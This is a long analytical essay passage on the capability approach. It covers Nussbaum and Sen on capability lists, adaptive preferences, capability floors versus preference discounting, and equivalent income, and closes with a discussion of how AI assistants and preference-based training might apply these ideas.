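Nussbaum answers that anyone who cares about justice has to commit to some list. At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, as Nussbaum reports, Sen said that freedom is always good in itself, even though people can use it badly, just as male strength is good even though a man can use it to beat women. She objects that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to turn people away because of their race, which has no good use. A society therefore has to say which freedoms it will protect, and once it names a few it has begun a list. Even respect for different ways of life requires this, because a country that won't commit itself to free speech and freedom of religion does not really protect them.

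Nussbaum lets each nation settle the details of the list, but not write its own. She refuses to say that girls are entitled to schooling only in countries that already think so. That would mean giving in to existing preferences, which Sen has spent his career opposing. She points out that Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists were right before most people agreed with them, and that bold moral claims like theirs are part of public discussion.

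Nussbaum's and Sen's positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Nussbaum describes her list as open-ended and expects to revise it, so Sen's objection to a fixed list doesn't apply to hers. Sen judges a claimed human right by whether it would survive open and informed discussion, including with people in other countries, so he doesn't think a repressive government can refute it by ignoring it.

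Sen and Nussbaum still disagree about what makes an item belong on the list. Sen thinks this ultimately depends on whether the item survives public discussion. Nussbaum thinks it depends mainly on an argument about what a life with dignity requires, with people's agreement as supporting evidence. If a long, free and well-informed discussion ended by rejecting schooling for girls, it seems Sen would have to accept the result. Nussbaum would lose one of her reasons for the entitlement but keep the others.

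Sen can reply that a discussion with that result probably wasn't free, and he would often be right. But his reply depends on what counts as free, and a discussion can seem open to those allowed to speak even when others are excluded. To show that democratic discussion isn't only a Western idea, Sen quotes Nelson Mandela's account of the local meetings he watched as a boy, where everyone who wanted to speak did so. In the same passage of his autobiography, Mandela admits that women were second-class citizens there.

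Sen needs to say who must take part in the public discussion and what they must know, which is difficult without some view of what matters in a life. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure of reflective scrutiny cannot avoid perfectionist assumptions, although Sen intends it to be neutral about content. Letting the public choose the list reduces the theorist's influence but does not remove it, because the theorist still designs the discussion.

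### How Nussbaum built hers

Nussbaum began with the philosophical argument about dignity and then looked for evidence that other people would accept the results. Her method is a version of what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which you compare a theory with the moral judgements you are surest of and, where they conflict, revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. She looked for corrections in academic discussions between people from different cultures and in women's groups designed to be free of hierarchy and intimidation.

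Two items on the list changed as a result. Early versions included little about property, which Nussbaum regarded as merely a means to other things. She admits that teaching in an American law school influenced her, because people there who talked about property rights were usually attacking redistribution. In India she found that women cared intensely about inheriting on equal terms with men and owning land in their own names. She concluded that her thinking had been muddled and gave property a much more prominent place.

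The other change is still disputed. Nussbaum added a relationship to animals and the natural world to the list because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life could be truly human without one. Some South Asian participants had never thought this very important, actively disliked animals, and considered the item a romantic flourish when people were suffering. Others complained that the whole list was too centred on human beings. Nussbaum accepts that there is no consensus and that this should lower everyone's confidence in the item, but she has kept it.

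In both cases a demand was enough to add an item to the list, but in the second an objection was not enough to remove it. Nussbaum usually discounts an objection on the grounds that it comes from deprivation, but that reason is hard to apply here. She doesn't suggest that the South Asian participants had been deprived of animals, and their dislike looks like an ordinary difference in taste.

### Whose answers count?

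Jaggar thinks this method leaves too much to the person using it. Nussbaum seems to have had very few long conversations with women from non-Western countries outside universities and charities, perhaps only the two with Vasanti and Jayamma. Most people at the larger meetings were Westerners. Readers also learn what the women said through Nussbaum's interpretation, and the women might not have agreed that their remarks supported her list rather than someone else's.

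Better evidence would not remove Jaggar's other objections. Reflective equilibrium shows only that a set of judgements is coherent. A philosopher who started from different intuitions, or talked to different people, might arrive at a different but equally coherent list. And when an oppressed woman's wishes conflict with the list, Jaggar says, an unidentified "we" decides that her wishes are adaptive, without asking whether "our" wishes might be corrupt. Since the philosophers are often Western and the women often live in former colonies, Jaggar concludes that the method is illiberal and likely to be neocolonial.

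The objection about one-sidedness is the hardest to answer, because rich people adapt too. Nussbaum notes that privileged people get used to being pampered and may be unusually discontented when it stops. A professor who has always had a private study may sincerely believe that nobody can live with dignity without one. A method that checks only poor people's preferences for distortion will miss mistakes like the professor's.

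Letting people take part as equals doesn't mean that everybody's view should count equally as evidence. Jaggar wants women to take part in moral discussion as equals, so she has to assume from the start that they are equals. Even if many men said that wives should keep quiet at meetings, she would not count this as evidence that wives should. Nussbaum and Jaggar both begin with moral convictions they won't put to a vote. Nussbaum begins with more, and she needs to defend each one.

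### Ways of limiting the theorist's discretion

In her 2003 article *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, Robeyns offered a checklist for selecting capabilities. Under it, the list-maker should write out the list and defend it, explain why her method suits the task, and choose a level of generality that fits the purpose. She should work in at least two stages, first drawing up an ideal list and then cutting it down to what is practical. The list should leave out nothing important, and no item should be reducible to another. Robeyns used this procedure to study gender inequality in Western countries and arrived at fourteen capabilities, including some that Nussbaum doesn't list separately, such as mobility, domestic work and care, and control over one's own time.

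Working in two stages makes omissions visible. Suppose a ministry has no data on domestic violence. A researcher who starts from the available data will leave safety out, and readers may never notice. If she starts from an ideal list, she will include safety and note that nobody has measured it, and someone may then decide to do so.

The course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* express doubt that Robeyns's method differs much from Nussbaum's, because both propose a list to highly educated audiences, revise it in response to their comments and repeat the process. This fairly describes who does the choosing, but the checklist at least makes it easier for an outsider to find the step at which the chooser went wrong.

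The development economist Sabina Alkire gave poor people a larger part. In *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), she evaluated three small Oxfam-supported projects in Pakistan: goat-rearing, literacy classes for women and making rose garlands. She began with a few broad dimensions of human life, adapted from the philosopher John Finnis, including life and health, knowledge, friendship, work and play, and religion. Finnis identifies such dimensions by repeatedly asking why a person does something, until the person gives a reason that needs no further explanation. A woman may sell garlands to earn money for medicine, but it would be odd to ask why she wants to be well. Alkire used the dimensions to prompt discussion, and the participants said what had changed in their lives and which changes mattered most.

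A conventional comparison of costs and earnings made the literacy classes look like a poor investment, because there was little paid work for the women who attended. But the women valued what the classes had taught them about being men's equals and solving their own problems, which an evaluator who asked only about income would have missed. The prompts could also distort the answers, since a person who hears a visitor say "friendship" may mention friends out of politeness. Alkire's procedure is better suited to judging a project than to writing a constitution, because the women can report how a class affected them but cannot speak for the rest of Pakistan.

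In 2007 Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard advised the Equalities Review, which the government had set up, on how to measure inequality in Britain. They first derived a core list of capabilities from international human rights treaties, then refined and extended it through discussions with the public and with people at high risk of discrimination or disadvantage. The final list covered ten areas of life, including health, physical security, education, legal security, and identity, expression and self-respect.

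Because the treaty stage comes first, protection from torture is on the list from the start, even if nobody in a workshop in Leeds would have thought of it. Starting with treaties also gives the researchers a good justification for their right to choose, because Britain had already agreed to be bound by these standards. A philosopher with her own list can't offer this justification, and neither could researchers in a country that had never ratified the treaties. But the governments that negotiated the treaties can overlook things too.

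### What people add and leave out

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tested Nussbaum's list in *Disadvantage* (2007). They interviewed roughly a hundred people in Britain and Israel, including disadvantaged people and professionals who worked with them. The interviewers first asked an open question about what matters in life, then showed people a list based on Nussbaum's ten items and asked what they would change and which items were most important.

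Wolff and de-Shalit's revised list included being able to do good to others, to live within the law and to understand the law. Someone who has never been poor could easily overlook these. A woman who depends on her neighbours may mind being unable to return favours as much as being short of money. A mother who can feed her children only by working illegally has to choose between hunger and the fear of arrest. Six of Nussbaum's items, not including play or other species, stood out as especially important: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought.

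Wolff and de-Shalit didn't turn these answers into exact weights. They suggest checking how far the result depends on the weights at all. Suppose three people have the following scores out of ten:

| | Health | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 2 | 3 |
| **Omar** | 4 | 9 |
| **Lena** | 8 | 4 |

If health has weight w and affiliation has weight 1 − w, their totals are

Ruth: 3 − w  Omar: 9 − 5w  Lena: 4 + 4w

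Omar is better off than Lena if w is below 5/9 and worse off if it is above, so people who disagree about the importance of health will disagree about which of them is better off. But Ruth has the lowest total whatever w is, so a government can help her first and settle the weights later.

Grewal and colleagues (2006), a team of British health researchers, built their list from interviews with 40 people aged 65 or over instead of starting from an expert list. They asked what mattered in the interviewees' lives and drew five items from the answers: attachment to other people, security, having a role, enjoyment and control. Health is not among the five because the interviewees minded illness mainly for what it stopped them doing. Coast and colleagues (2008) then obtained weights for the items by describing imaginary lives in terms of the five items to 255 older people and asking which feature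 of each life was best and which was worst. On the resulting scale, a person with the highest level of all five items scores 1, of which attachment contributes about 0.25 and enjoyment about 0.17.

Health was one of the most important items in Wolff and de-Shalit's study but absent from the health researchers' list, perhaps partly because Wolff and de-Shalit showed people a list that included it. The studies also had different purposes. The health researchers wanted to know how much care improves the rest of a person's life, so it made sense to keep health separate. Their list would be a poor basis for a constitution, because it has no separate item for access to a doctor or the right to vote. This supports Sen's view that what belongs on a list depends on its use.

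The weights also depend on what people have got used to. If lonely old people have stopped expecting visitors, they may not choose loneliness as the worst feature of an imaginary life, and attachment will get a lower weight than it should. The researchers would then have to decide whether to correct the weight.

### The circle

If deprivation changes what people want, it may also change what they say should be on the list. Ignoring this would let adaptation shape the standard meant to correct for it. But anyone who corrects people's answers must know what deprived them of good judgement, and to know this she seems to need a list already.

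Suppose a hundred villagers are asked whether the list should include schooling for girls, and 44 say yes and 56 say no. One official thinks people who never went to school can't judge the question, so he counts only the 40 who did, and they favour schooling by 32 to 8. A second official thinks people without religious instruction can't judge it, so he counts only the 50 who had that instruction, and they oppose schooling by 40 to 10. Each believes he has found out what the villagers would say if nothing had impaired their judgement. They get opposite results because the first official had already put schooling on his list of things people need, and the second had put religious instruction on his instead.

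Nussbaum considers a version of this problem and answers that nobody's desires adapt completely. She quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. She thinks culture can blunt the desires for food, movement, security, health and the use of reason, but cannot remove them. The evidence on how far people adapt is patchy, but it gives her some support. Her answer works better for hunger than for the vote, which most people in history lived without and many probably never thought about. She also accepts that some lasting desires are bad, such as the desire to hurt people, so she still has to decide which ones belong on the list.

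### Ways out of the circle

A mixed group should choose a better list than a uniform one, because people who have lived differently have adapted to different things. Landless women may have stopped thinking about land, for example, and their brothers have never had to think about who cooks. Sen wants to widen the group beyond national borders. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that we can judge our own sentiments only by viewing them from a certain distance, as other people would. He applies this to rich and poor countries, citing the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and the death penalty in parts of the United States. This partly answers Jaggar's complaint, because the philosopher's own society is examined too.

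The distant critic need not be a foreigner. Lisowska's *How to Taste Diversity* discusses an early paper by Sen and Nussbaum that uses Indian examples to argue that every tradition contains disagreement and can change without outside pressure. An official who wants to question a village's view of girls' schooling can therefore look for villagers who already question it. But he will also find villagers who think the village has become too lax, and he still won't know whom to believe.

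Consulting a diverse group doesn't help when everyone in it has adapted to the same thing. If men and women, rich and poor, all assume that wives obey their husbands, a larger sample will only make that assumption look better supported. People then need to see an alternative, for example by visiting a town where women run businesses or talking to women from similar backgrounds who have lived differently. Somebody still has to choose the alternatives, but she can include some that she dislikes. If the organizer also takes the villagers to meet contented women who keep strict seclusion, and the villagers still prefer the town, she has better evidence than if she had shown them only the town.

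Sen and Nussbaum both recommend repeated revision as the remedy. A government could adopt a provisional list, secure the items on it, and ask people again ten years later, when fewer of them are hungry or afraid. Lisowska finds a similar process in Nussbaum's early work on ethics, where a decision about a particular case can change the general principle someone brought to it. For example, deciding what you owe one friend may change your idea of friendship.

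Revision can also be circular, because people get attached to what they are used to. After ten years of the first official's list, most villagers will probably approve of schooling, and after ten years of the second's they may approve of religious instruction just as strongly. To test whether revision corrects mistakes, one would have to start with different lists in different places and see whether the lists become more alike. If they do so without pressure on anyone to agree, the items they share are unlikely to reflect only the habits of whoever wrote the first draft.

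Starting with as short a list as possible would also help. Anyone who treats people's answers as evidence has a reason to make sure that they understand the question, aren't answering under threat, and aren't too hungry or ill to think about it. This applies equally to Sen, Nussbaum, Jaggar and both officials. So physical safety, enough food, basic health, freedom to speak and access to information can go on the starting list without anyone first agreeing on what makes a life good. The rule that a woman's answer counts as much as her husband's is different, because it rests on the moral premise that they are equals.

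People who have these things can then discuss the rest of the list. Schooling has a good chance of being added early, since someone who can read is harder to mislead about the other items. Play and concern for other species would have to win support. If they didn't, Nussbaum could not easily attribute their rejection to adaptation, because the people rejecting them would be safe, fed, informed and free to disagree with her.

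## Should preferences be discounted, or capabilities guaranteed as a floor?

A society that has agreed on a list of capabilities, however short, still has to decide how to use it. It can discount preferences, using the list to decide how much each person's preference counts. Or it can count everyone's preferences equally but set a capability floor, ruling out any option that would leave someone below a minimum level of a listed capability. Nussbaum does both, and they can lead to different decisions.

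Let X be the set of options open to a society, and let u₁(x) again be the strength of the first person's preference for option x. Under discounting, the society looks through all of X for the option with the highest total

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every w between 0 and 1

Under a floor, every w stays at 1, but the society looks through a smaller set of options:

F = {x in X : cᵢⱼ(x) ≥ tⱼ for every person i and every listed capability j}

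Here cᵢⱼ(x) is the level of capability j that person i would have if the society chose x, and tⱼ is the threshold for that capability. An option that leaves anyone below any threshold is not in F, however many people want it.

### A vote on a literacy class

Take an invented village of 100 adults that votes on whether to open a literacy class for women. Thirty vote for it and seventy against. Of the seventy, 45 are women who never went to school, and an official suspects that their preferences are adaptive. Whether the class opens depends on the weight he gives them:

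| Weight of the 45 votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | No class |
| 1/2 | 30 | 47.5 | No class |
| 1/9 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 0 | 30 | 25 | Class opens |

The break-even weight, where 25 + 45w equals 30, is one ninth. An official who wants the class to open therefore has to come close to ignoring the 45 women. If he compromises on a weight of one half, he tells them that their opinions are worth half as much as their neighbours', and the class still doesn't open.

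Even with a weight of zero, misjudging a few of the women can reverse the result. Suppose six of the 45, or 13 per cent, had thought the matter over and decided that they couldn't spare the time from paid work. If the official restores their votes, the class loses by 31 to 30.

Discounting also works only if most of the remaining voters support the class. In the next village, 24 people vote for a class and 76 against, and again 45 of the opponents are women who never went to school. Without those 45 votes, the class still loses, 31 to 24. The women there need a class just as much, but they don't get one because their neighbours are less sympathetic.

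If the national constitution guarantees every adult the chance to learn to read, neither village votes on whether to have a class. The councils must open one, any woman may stay away, and no official has to find out why anybody thinks as she does. The villagers can still vote on the details, and the 45 women's votes count in full. Suppose the women want the class in the evening, after they return from the fields, and the other 55 people in the first village prefer the morning by 40 to 15. The evening wins by 60 to 40. An official who had stopped counting the women's votes would have chosen the morning, when few of them could come. A careful official would discount only their opposition to the class and still count their views about the timetable, but he would have to make that distinction in every later decision.

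### What Nussbaum's texts support

The discounting rule comes from *Women and Human Development*, but Nussbaum's 2001 article supports using the capabilities list both to discount preferences and to set a guaranteed floor. The floor requires only her claim in the article that some objects of desire are politically more central than others. Discounting also requires her claim that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy.

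Some passages in Nussbaum's later books describe a floor. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she says that the political goal is to get everyone above a threshold of combined capability, and that people remain free to use it or not. She also expects virtually everyone who uses the approach to agree that governments should prohibit slavery "even if favored by a majority". This prohibition doesn't depend on anyone having an adaptive preference, since the majority might consist of slaveholders who have had every advantage, and a rule that discounts preferences formed in deprivation would not apply to them.

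In *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique* (2009), the legal scholar Mark Stein quotes similar passages from Nussbaum's other work. In *Frontiers of Justice*, she writes that a society may not pursue overall advantage in a way that slights any citizen's claim to the central capabilities. In the article *The Costs of Tragedy*, she considers a choice between policies, some of which would violate a fundamental entitlement, and finds an extremely strong case for "striking the tragedy-bearing alternatives off the list". She is describing the set F in words, since she removes options and leaves the weights unchanged.

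Nussbaum can both discount adaptive preferences and guarantee capabilities as a floor without contradiction, because discounting applies when a constitution is chosen and the floor applies to government under it. But a vote that leaves out the opponents cannot justify the list of capabilities, so she needs a separate argument that women are entitled to learn to read. That argument supports the floor directly. Discounting is then needed only to explain why opposition from people who never had the chance to read is weak evidence against the entitlement.

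### Is a floor discounting under another name?

A villager who voted against the class may not care whether officials discounted her preference or guaranteed a floor, because the class opened despite her vote. In a choice between two options, an official can usually find weights that give the same result as a floor. In the first village, any weight below 3/7 on all seventy opponents would open the class.

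The floor overrides more people than discounting does. Discounting sets aside 45 votes, while the floor overrides all 70 opponents, including 25 whose votes the official had no reason to discount. Anyone who objects to discounting because it overrides a majority should object to the floor even more.

The two rules differ most clearly when everyone agrees. Suppose all 100 villagers vote against the class. No choice of weights can open it, because nobody voted for it, but under the floor it opens anyway. So a floor can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that one option is better than another if some people get more utility from it and nobody gets less. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that every non-welfarist way of assessing policy violates this principle. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu derive that result as a special case of a more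 general one in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (2008).

Whether this counts against floors depends on how the villagers came to agree. If the women oppose the class because they have never imagined reading, their agreement doesn't justify having no class. But if none of them attends, the village wastes the teacher's pay. The council could avoid this waste and keep the entitlement by promising to start a class within a month if even one woman asks. That would cost very little, but the women most used to illiteracy are the least likely to ask.

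The more important difference is how the government must justify itself to people. An official who discounts preferences must claim that 45 particular women have unreliable opinions because of how they grew up. Under a floor, he tells all 70 opponents that a majority may not decide whether a woman gets the chance to read, just as it may not decide whether she gets to vote. He can say this even to people whose judgement he admires. He may be wrong that reading belongs on the list, but anyone can read the list and dispute it, while a woman would find it much harder to dispute an official's theory about her own mind. So for capabilities that belong on the list, a floor seems better than discounting, if a society can afford it.

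### What floors cost

The women who voted against the class may have had a better use for the money. Suppose the class costs 60,000 rupees a year and the village charges each adult 600. The 45 women then together pay 27,000 rupees for something they didn't ask for, and some of them would rather have spent it on food or trips to market. Their complaint is reasonable whether or not their preferences are adaptive. Nussbaum can answer part of it, because she makes the nation responsible for securing capabilities and thinks rich nations should give a substantial part of their income to poor ones. But a ministry that pays for the class could have spent the same money on a road the women did want.

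The resources needed to guarantee a floor depend on where the threshold is set. A few weeks of lessons may be enough if being able to read means signing one's name, but the class may have to run for two years if it means following a newspaper. According to Stein, Nussbaum wants governments to consider the other capabilities when they set each threshold, and to avoid utopian levels. She allows some variation between societies, but holds that a country that provides free education only up to the age of twelve has failed in its duty.

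This rules out some thresholds without choosing one. If people vote on the threshold, low expectations again influence the standard, since those who have never read a newspaper may sincerely think that being able to sign their name is enough. Setting a specific minimum in the constitution would avoid that, but would make the minimum hard to change.

Stein's main objection applies once a society has set its thresholds. He reads Nussbaum as giving absolute priority to everyone below them, so that no benefit to people above the thresholds, however large, can justify withholding any improvement from a person below. For example, a man's paralysis might leave him far below the threshold for moving about. A million rupees' worth of treatment would let him move one more finger, and another million would make the finger a little stronger. He would never reach the threshold, but because he could always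 gain something, he would always have first claim on money that could otherwise pay for libraries and railways. Stein says that Nussbaum has never confronted this problem.

She could lower the threshold, but one low enough for this man to reach would protect almost nobody else. But in *The Costs of Tragedy*, she says that someone might keep an option that violates an entitlement if she suspected that the entitlement was too high. Stein thinks this leaves very little room for compromise and notes that the later book doesn't repeat the point.

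A better compromise would be prioritarianism, which Stein describes as a mixture of utilitarian and egalitarian ideas. A gain counts for more the worse off the recipient is, but a large enough gain to other people can outweigh it. The paralysed man's treatment would then count heavily without using up the whole budget. This puts weights back into the sum, but they work in the opposite direction from discounting. Because they depend on how badly off someone is, a benefit to the 45 women would count for more than the same benefit to their neighbours, whatever the women had said about the class.

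### When floors conflict or run out

Two floors conflict when a society cannot secure both. In the formal version, no option then passes every test, so F is empty and the rule selects nothing. Suppose people in fourteen villages are below some threshold, and a ministry can afford either literacy classes in ten of the villages or clean water in the other four. Nussbaum holds that no entitlement can substitute for another, so the ministry will wrong somebody whatever it does. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the ministry decide. Stein complains that Nussbaum has no principle for such cases. According to Stein, in practice she goes by roughly which option would do more good, which is sensible but is also what a utilitarian would do.

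Capability floors can also conflict for reasons other than money. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, points out that a gain in one person's capability can be another person's loss. In his example, a man is about to buy a woman's car for $600, but once he has a gun he can threaten her and take it for nothing. Nussbaum's list helps here, because it doesn't entitle anyone to a gun. But its third item includes both moving about freely and being safe from assault. If a court bans a violent husband from the market where his wife sells vegetables, it protects her safety by restricting his movement. That choice is easy because he is threatening her. It is harder when neither person has done anything wrong, as when one family's freedom to travel during an epidemic endangers another family's health.

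Once everyone is above every threshold, the floors give no more guidance. Parikh imagines a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line to a nearby city where some of its people could work, and says the town needs some measure of how much capability each would add. A floor doesn't provide one. Nussbaum accepts this limit deliberately, writing that political liberalism requires her to refrain from any comprehensive assessment of the quality of life in a society, whereas Sen thinks capabilities can provide one. On her view, the townspeople can settle the matter by voting, with every preference counted equally, including that of someone who has walked everywhere for so long that he no longer thinks about buses.

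A more troubling problem is that floors provide little basis for setting priorities among the people below them. In a survey of ways to measure well-being, the economists Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert associate Nussbaum with the view that a person is poor if she falls short on at least one dimension of life. This view separates the poor from the non-poor but doesn't compare people within either group. A woman who lacks only time to play would be in the same group as one who is hungry, ill and illiterate. Most people would want to help the second woman first, but the thresholds alone provide no basis for doing so.

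### Can we rank lives and respect people's own rankings?

To help the worst-off first, a government needs a finer comparison, and two principles for making it seem safe but are incompatible. The first, which economists call dominance, is that if one woman has more of every functioning than another, she is better off, whatever either of them values. The second is that if a woman prefers one life she could lead to another, the life she prefers is better for her. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, showed that dominance conflicts with even minimal respect for differences in what people or communities value. Decancq and colleagues give a short proof for two people, which is easier to follow with made-up numbers.

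Asha cares most about health, and Bina cares most about schooling. Each of them could lead one of two lives:

| | Healthier life | More schooled life |
|---|---|---|
| **Asha** | Health 6, schooling 2 | Health 3, schooling 7 |
| **Bina** | Health 7, schooling 3 | Health 2, schooling 6 |

Asha prefers her healthier life to her more schooled one, so it is better for her. Her more schooled life is better than Bina's more schooled life, because it has more health and more schooling. Bina prefers her more schooled life to her healthier one, so it is better for her. Bina's healthier life is better than Asha's healthier life, because it has more of both goods. Together, these four comparisons imply that Asha's healthier life is better than itself, which is impossible.

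Pattanaik and Xu's 2008 paper shows that the difficulty extends beyond living standards. It arises whenever somebody ranks one option above another if it is better on all of a few core qualities, and otherwise ranks them according to context. One of their examples, from the philosopher Caspar Hare, is a man choosing a car. He always prefers a car that is both more comfortable and more stylish. When these qualities conflict, he cares more about comfort if comparing two Mercedes and more about style if comparing two Bentleys. Pattanaik and Xu prove that such a ranking cannot be both transitive and continuous. Transitive means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Continuous means, roughly, that a small enough change in one quality doesn't reverse a clear preference. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) finds a similar incoherence in theories that compare people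 by their resources, if those theories also respect each person's own conception of the good.

Someone who thinks well-being is objective will keep dominance and give up the idea that Asha's and Bina's preferences settle what is better for them, while someone who cares more about personal choice will give up dominance. A floor avoids the contradiction by making fewer comparisons. If the threshold is 5 for both health and schooling, all four lives fall short, and if it is 2 for both, none does. The floor doesn't imply in either case that one of these lives is better than another. A government can use it to act on the most serious deprivations without solving the problem of how to rank the lives.

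### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey and his co-authors give up dominance and keep people's own rankings, but they don't think this requires going back to measuring happiness. *What good is happiness?* (Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq 2008) compares an average Icelander who has a university degree, an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years with an average person in Sierra Leone who has no schooling, an income of $806 and a life expectancy of 41.8 years. If both had adapted to their circumstances, they might report the same satisfaction, yet both might strongly prefer the Icelander's life, with good reason. A government that treated them as equally well off would ignore a preference they share.

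There is some evidence that satisfaction and preferences diverge in this way. Decancq and colleagues cite studies of people who had lost a limb. After adapting, these people may report good satisfaction scores again, but they still express a strong aversion to disability.

Fleurbaey and his co-authors therefore propose to measure well-being by equivalent income. To calculate it, we choose a reference level for everything in life except income, such as normal health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with the reference level, she would find exactly as good as her present life. This comes to

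equivalent income = actual income − what she would give up to reach the reference level

Suppose Savita earns 2,000 rupees a month, cannot read, and rates her satisfaction with life at eight out of ten. She would give up 500 rupees a month to be able to read, so if the reference level is being able to read, her equivalent income is 1,500. Her neighbour also earns 2,000 but can read, so her equivalent income is 2,000, and she rates her satisfaction at six. A government that went by satisfaction would help the neighbour first, but one that went by equivalent income would first help Savita, who still wants to read although she has learned to be cheerful without it.

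Meena also earns 2,000 rupees and cannot read. She has always assumed that reading is for men, and she would not give up anything to learn how. Her equivalent income is therefore 2,000, which makes her as well off by this measure as the neighbour who can read. Even if she earned only 1,700 rupees, she would count as better off than Savita, who has more money and reads no worse. Equivalent income corrects for Savita's adapted satisfaction but cannot correct for Meena's adapted preference.

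Fleurbaey and his co-authors could reply that they mean well-informed preferences, but that reply has the same limit as Harsanyi's view. If Meena knows the facts and still doesn't want to read, anyone using the measure must accept her answer.

Decancq and colleagues discuss the objection that people are not responsible for preferences shaped by their upbringing. They answer that upbringing and circumstances shape choices too, so if we excuse people for everything with such causes, they may be responsible for very little. They also cite the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that a person cannot both identify with his preferences and ask for compensation for them as if they were a handicap. This is a good answer to a man who wants a subsidy for his taste in champagne, but a poor one in Meena's case, because she isn't asking for compensation, and her preference makes her seem to need less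 help than she does.

Decancq and colleagues also ask whether someone who has been ill for many years can judge what she would give up for normal health. They describe a way to allow for this uncertainty by giving each person a range of equivalent incomes. Suppose Meena can say only that reading might be worth anything from nothing to 900 rupees a month, so her equivalent income is between 1,100 and 2,000. Savita has helped her children with their homework and has a clearer idea, so hers is between 1,400 and 1,600. One person is certainly better off than another only if the bottom of her range is above the top of the other's. These ranges overlap, so the rule doesn't rank the two women. It is more honest to leave them unranked than to treat Meena as well off, but the ranges will tend to be widest for people who have gone without something all their lives.

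Researchers also need a reliable way to find out what people would give up. They can study people's choices, ask them directly, or infer the answer from how their satisfaction varies with their income and health. Choices reveal little about things people cannot choose, such as being free of an inherited illness. Fleurbaey and colleagues have asked people in Marseilles directly about income and health, but economists disagree about whether answers to such hypothetical questions are valid. *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income* (da Costa, Decancq and colleagues, 2024) gives an overview of these methods.

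A floor entitles Meena to a literacy class however little she would pay for it, which equivalent income does not. But if the ministry can open only ten classes this year, it still has to decide where to begin. If it goes by equivalent income, it will send teachers to women like Savita and leave Meena's village until last. Using literacy rates may get a teacher to Meena sooner, but they don't measure how much more Savita wants to learn. Literacy rates seem the better guide for choosing villages, since Meena is as entitled to a class as Savita and her village shouldn't lose its turn because she doesn't ask for one. Within a village, the teacher can give the first places to the women who ask for them. Equivalent income is more useful for choices like that between the pool and the bus line, where nobody is entitled to either.

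## How could an AI system apply the capabilities standard?

A ministry deciding where to send literacy teachers can look up which villages have no school. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT usually has only the few sentences a user has typed. It also can't open a school or pay a benefit. The most it can do is avoid taking options away from people and help them find and use the ones they have. So the capabilities standard has to change before an AI system can apply it, and the change depends on where people's preferences enter the system.

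### Requests, ratings and decisions about many people

Users express preferences most obviously in their requests. An assistant discounts a request if it gives the user less of what she asked for because of a judgement about how she came to want it. A floor would instead limit what the assistant does for any user, whatever her reasons. For example, the assistant might always point out when a week's meal plan it produces has too little food in it.

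Preferences also enter through training. Developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that these raters are mostly judging whether a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not expressing what they want for themselves. Adaptive preferences therefore tend to reach the assistant through raters' judgments of what makes a good reply. A rater who is used to husbands controlling the money may mark down a reply that questions this arrangement, even though the rater's own money isn't at stake.

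The usual training method combines raters' judgements in much the same way as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. Suppose 100 raters rank three replies to a woman whose husband controls her pay. Reply A gives her a budget, reply B gives her the budget and mentions where she can get advice, and reply C refuses to help with the budget and urges her to leave him. Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, the totals are

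A: 60 × 2 = 120  B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140  C: 40 × 1 = 40

With reply C included, reply B wins, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. So the developer's choice of which replies to include affects the outcome before anyone discounts a rating.

A developer could discount adaptive preferences here by giving less weight to raters who had grown up without alternatives, but would need to know their histories. The developer could set a floor by ruling out some replies however well they scored. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider both types of rule, though not as a way to deal with adaptation. A developer could give certain people a veto, or choose raters from the group that a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it. Choosing raters this way conflicts with discounting, because women whose husbands have taken their wages know most about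 what that is like but are also the most likely to have got used to it.

Finally, an AI system may make or advise on decisions that affect many people, such as who gets housing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common theoretical argument for letting such a system add up people's preferences, based on a theorem of Harsanyi's. If the system and all the people satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

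In that sum, each person has one weight, which is the same for every option. A system that uses the sum can't ignore a woman's opposition to a literacy class and still count in full her view of when the class should meet. It would have to give her less weight on everything or rewrite her utility function before adding it to the others. A floor doesn't fit the theorem either, since it can overrule a unanimous preference, but it doesn't change her stated preferences.

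### What have researchers proposed?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues earlier made a general case against treating preference satisfaction as the goal of AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in line with human values. They cite Sen and Nussbaum on adaptive preferences and ask how an assistant should treat someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive environment. They think serving her informed preferences, in roughly Harsanyi's sense, works when she is mistaken about something but not when her values themselves have changed.

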